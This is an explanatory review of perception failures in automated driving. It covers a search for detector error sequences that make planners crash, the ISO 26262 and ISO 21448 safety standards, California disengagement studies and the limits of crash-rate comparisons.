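The study tested two planners in five simulated scenarios. The researchers first adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. In all five scenarios, the search still found errors that caused a crash. Most of these error sequences scored higher than 99% of the real-scene results from BEVFusion, the detector being modelled.

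In one left turn across oncoming traffic, the planner crashed after a single missed detection out of 390. The other detections had an average position error of 6 centimetres, and the nuScenes detection score was 0.98 out of 1. The planner was harder to disrupt when following another car. In that scenario, the best-scoring sequence on one measure still had 63 missed detections out of 473 and an average position error of 55 centimetres.

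The harmful errors occurred mostly when the ego vehicle was close to the vehicle it hit. The search generally left other vehicles' detections intact. It also tended to shift successive boxes consistently, which caused tracking errors. Suppose a stationary car's box moves 10 centimetres to the left in each of five successive detections, a tenth of a second apart. The position error never exceeds half a metre, but the track has a false sideways speed of 1 m/s. A forecast three seconds ahead puts the car 3 metres further to the left. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel out.

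These crashes depended on a precise combination of errors, and small random changes usually prevented them. Yet the sequences were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all such sequences, so their search doesn't show how often one would occur on the road. The simulation also contained only cars, which did not react to the ego vehicle. Even so, the result shows that a high detection score can't establish that a planner is safe.

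### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

No component had broken in the left-turn crash. Car makers use separate safety standards for broken components and for working ones that perform too poorly. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in a camera or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a lidar that can't detect a child behind a bus. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

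In tests, insufficient performance seems to be a more common problem than faults. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) summarises an earlier analysis of more than 2,500 reports from California in 2021. That analysis attributed 69% of the events to insufficient performance and 14% to faults. The rest were unclear or involved the system correctly handing over control.

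ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where 3 is hardest to control). When severity and controllability are at least 1, the sum of the three numbers determines the grade. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, and 7 gives A. At 6 or below, the grade is QM, for "quality management", meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that some engineers wrongly treat QM components as harmless. The researchers, from the chip company Qualcomm, analysed a driver assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, a driver may let go where steering is still necessary. Under ISO 26262, they graded this hazard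 as QM because the driver remained responsible. Under ISO 21448, they gave it a severity of 2, meaning severe injuries that the victim would probably survive, and a controllability of 2, and concluded that the remaining risk needed further assessment.

ISO 21448 also covers hazards that developers don't yet know about. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Adee, 2023, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*). Developers reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it operates, and they look for unknown ones through random tests and driving on real roads.

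Adee criticises the cause trees that the standard suggests for this work because they treat basic causes as independent and as either present or absent. Rain, for example, varies in strength and changes both visibility and the road surface. In a study of lidar detection, the experts' original model left out traffic density, which Adee's own method identified as a possible cause of missed vehicles. That is plausible, since dense traffic hides more vehicles.

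### From a hidden stop sign to a collision

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply the chain of causes in ISO 21448 to neural networks. For a hypothetical stop sign partly hidden by a branch, the chain would be:

1. **Triggering condition:** The branch covers part of the sign.
2. **Functional insufficiency:** The detector is poor at recognising partly hidden signs.
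3. **Output insufficiency:** The sign is missing from the object list until the car is 30 metres away.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** The car brakes too late and passes the sign.
5. **Harm:** It hits someone who is crossing.

The road surface partly determines whether the third step leads to the fourth. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h (30 mph), with a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. With the same perception error in both cases, a car that detects the sign at 30 metres stops with 4 metres to spare on the dry road but passes the sign at about 36 km/h on the wet road.

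Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested several camera-based detectors on stop signs, mainly in simulation. Poor light from fog or a low sun harmed detection most. Occlusion increased the differences between the detectors' results, and performance fell further when bad weather and occlusion combined. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs instead of driving data, so the results are better evidence of which conditions are difficult than of how badly a commercial car would perform.

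### What a list of deep-learning concerns covers

Abrecht and colleagues, safety engineers and researchers at Bosch, list fourteen reasons why a neural network for perception might perform inadequately. They call these "safety concerns". Several could explain the late detection of the sign:

| Possible cause | Safety concern |
|---|---|
| The training images include few half-covered signs | Insufficient coverage of the real world |
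| Labellers skipped signs that were mostly hidden | Insufficient labelling quality |
| A slight movement of the branch changes the result | Brittleness |
| The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right | Difficulty of measuring uncertainty |
| The test score counts near and distant signs equally | Evaluation that ignores safety |

The list fits partial occlusion well, because a better network might have recognised the sign, but it doesn't fit a child who was never in view. It excludes networks with memory by design, so it doesn't directly address losing track of a cyclist who rides behind a van. It doesn't cover forecasting either.

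Abrecht and colleagues' list covers missing relational context only indirectly, through mismatches between what developers intend, what they specify and what the network learns. If nobody specified that the network should report who is getting off a bus, it can meet its specification and still omit that important fact.

### Causes in disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports are the largest public source on how often each possible cause of failure occurs. A disengagement is an unplanned switch from automated to manual control during a test, initiated by either the system or a person. Companies that test in the state must report these events each year. Vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads between December 2024 and November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

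Three recent studies sort disengagements by cause. Khan and colleagues, working for the US Department of Transportation, used the California reports, as did Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025) in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested their own vehicle running Autoware on a 10-kilometre route in Germany for *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*.

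| Study | Sample | Coding method | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 14,778 reports, 2022–23 | Researchers read 542 distinct descriptions, then counted the reports that used each | 17% | 24% | 21% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | About 39,000 disengagements, 2019–22 | Six classes, including "operator takeover" | 10% | No such class | 17% |
| Seegert and colleagues | 30 disengagements in 236 km, 2025 | An expert reviewed the vehicle's logs | 40% | No such class | 27% |

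The German study has the best evidence for each event, since the annotator could examine what every module had received and produced. In one event, the software had failed to detect a bus. But 12 perception failures out of 30 events give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 58%, even if the events were independent. They may not have been, because the car repeated much the same route 26 times. The researchers excluded two further rides because they knew the lidar-based object detection wasn't working. That is reasonable for a study of normal operation, but it leaves one kind of perception failure out of the count.

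In the German study, a person initiated every disengagement, and the researchers explain that the system could not detect when it was operating beyond its limits. In the California reports that Khan and colleagues analysed, drivers initiated 86% of disengagements. These figures suggest that many failures were opaque to the system, but they don't show how many, because drivers also take over as a precaution. Seegert and colleagues judged six of their 30 interventions unnecessary.

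### Why the shares differ

Some of the variation between studies comes from how researchers count. Only about 4% of the descriptions in Khan and colleagues' sample were distinct, because companies reused the same wording. Prediction accounts for 24% of the reports but only about 11% of the distinct descriptions. Counting reports gives the most weight to companies that file the most, while counting distinct descriptions favors companies that vary their wording.

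A single company can also dominate a year's reports. Apple submitted 73% of them in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Between those years, the share attributed to planning fell from 30% to 9%, and the share attributed to prediction rose from 19% to 31%. To explain such shifts, Khan and colleagues point to companies joining and leaving, and to changes in testing, software and wording. Planning software across the industry is unlikely to have improved enough in a year to account for the drop.

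Some reports give no cause. "Operator takeover", the largest class in Kohanpour and colleagues' study at 39%, describes what the driver did but not why. Excluding those cases raises perception's share from 10% to 16% and planning's from 17% to 28%. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise dropped about 147,000 reports from two companies, partly because every driver takeover was labelled "operator takeover". It analysed only 5,731 of nearly 160,000 disengagements and attributed 21% to perception and 35% to planning.

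The categories also overlap. Suppose a child steps out from behind a bus and the test driver brakes. One company might report late detection, another a wrong forecast of the child's path, and a third an unsafe planned speed. All three descriptions could be accurate. Seegert and colleagues list a lack of "occlusion awareness" under planning, though it would count as perception in the broad sense used here. Their study also has no category for prediction, so any wrong forecast has to be classified under something else.

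Companies also decide which events to report. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo simulates what would have happened without the driver's intervention and disregards cases where the outcome would have been harmless. That makes sense for counting dangerous failures, but it is misleading to compare the resulting count with that of a company that reports every precautionary takeover. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but passes safely by luck, the failure may not appear in any company's count.

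The shares are therefore weak evidence about whether perception, prediction or planning causes most failures, though they show that problems in all three are common in testing. None of the studies has a category for missing relational context, so a high share for prediction can't show whether the software lacked that context or misused it.

### Crash reports and crash rates

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. These reports cover cars without a safety driver. They describe the crash and the conditions, but companies don't have to identify the software module at fault and can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential. Khan and colleagues planned to classify the causes of these crashes in later work. The order doesn't cover most near misses, so even a complete set of reports would leave out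 many of the errors that the experiments above produced.

Failure counts also need a comparison with human driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a secondary review, reports that automated vehicles had fewer police-reported crashes and fewer injury crashes per mile than a human benchmark. Waymo's own researchers produced the comparison, which covered about 7 million of the more than 200 million miles the company had driven by 2026. Such comparisons depend on matching the roads and the reporting rules, since people often don't report minor crashes to the police.

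Deaths are too rare for a comparison of that size. US traffic has roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, and farther if any deaths occurred.

A good overall crash rate can also hide a weakness in one situation. Suppose 1% of human drivers' crashes happen near stopped school buses. If an automated fleet has twice the human crash rate there and 80% fewer crashes everywhere else, its overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.218 of the human rate, a reduction of about 78%.
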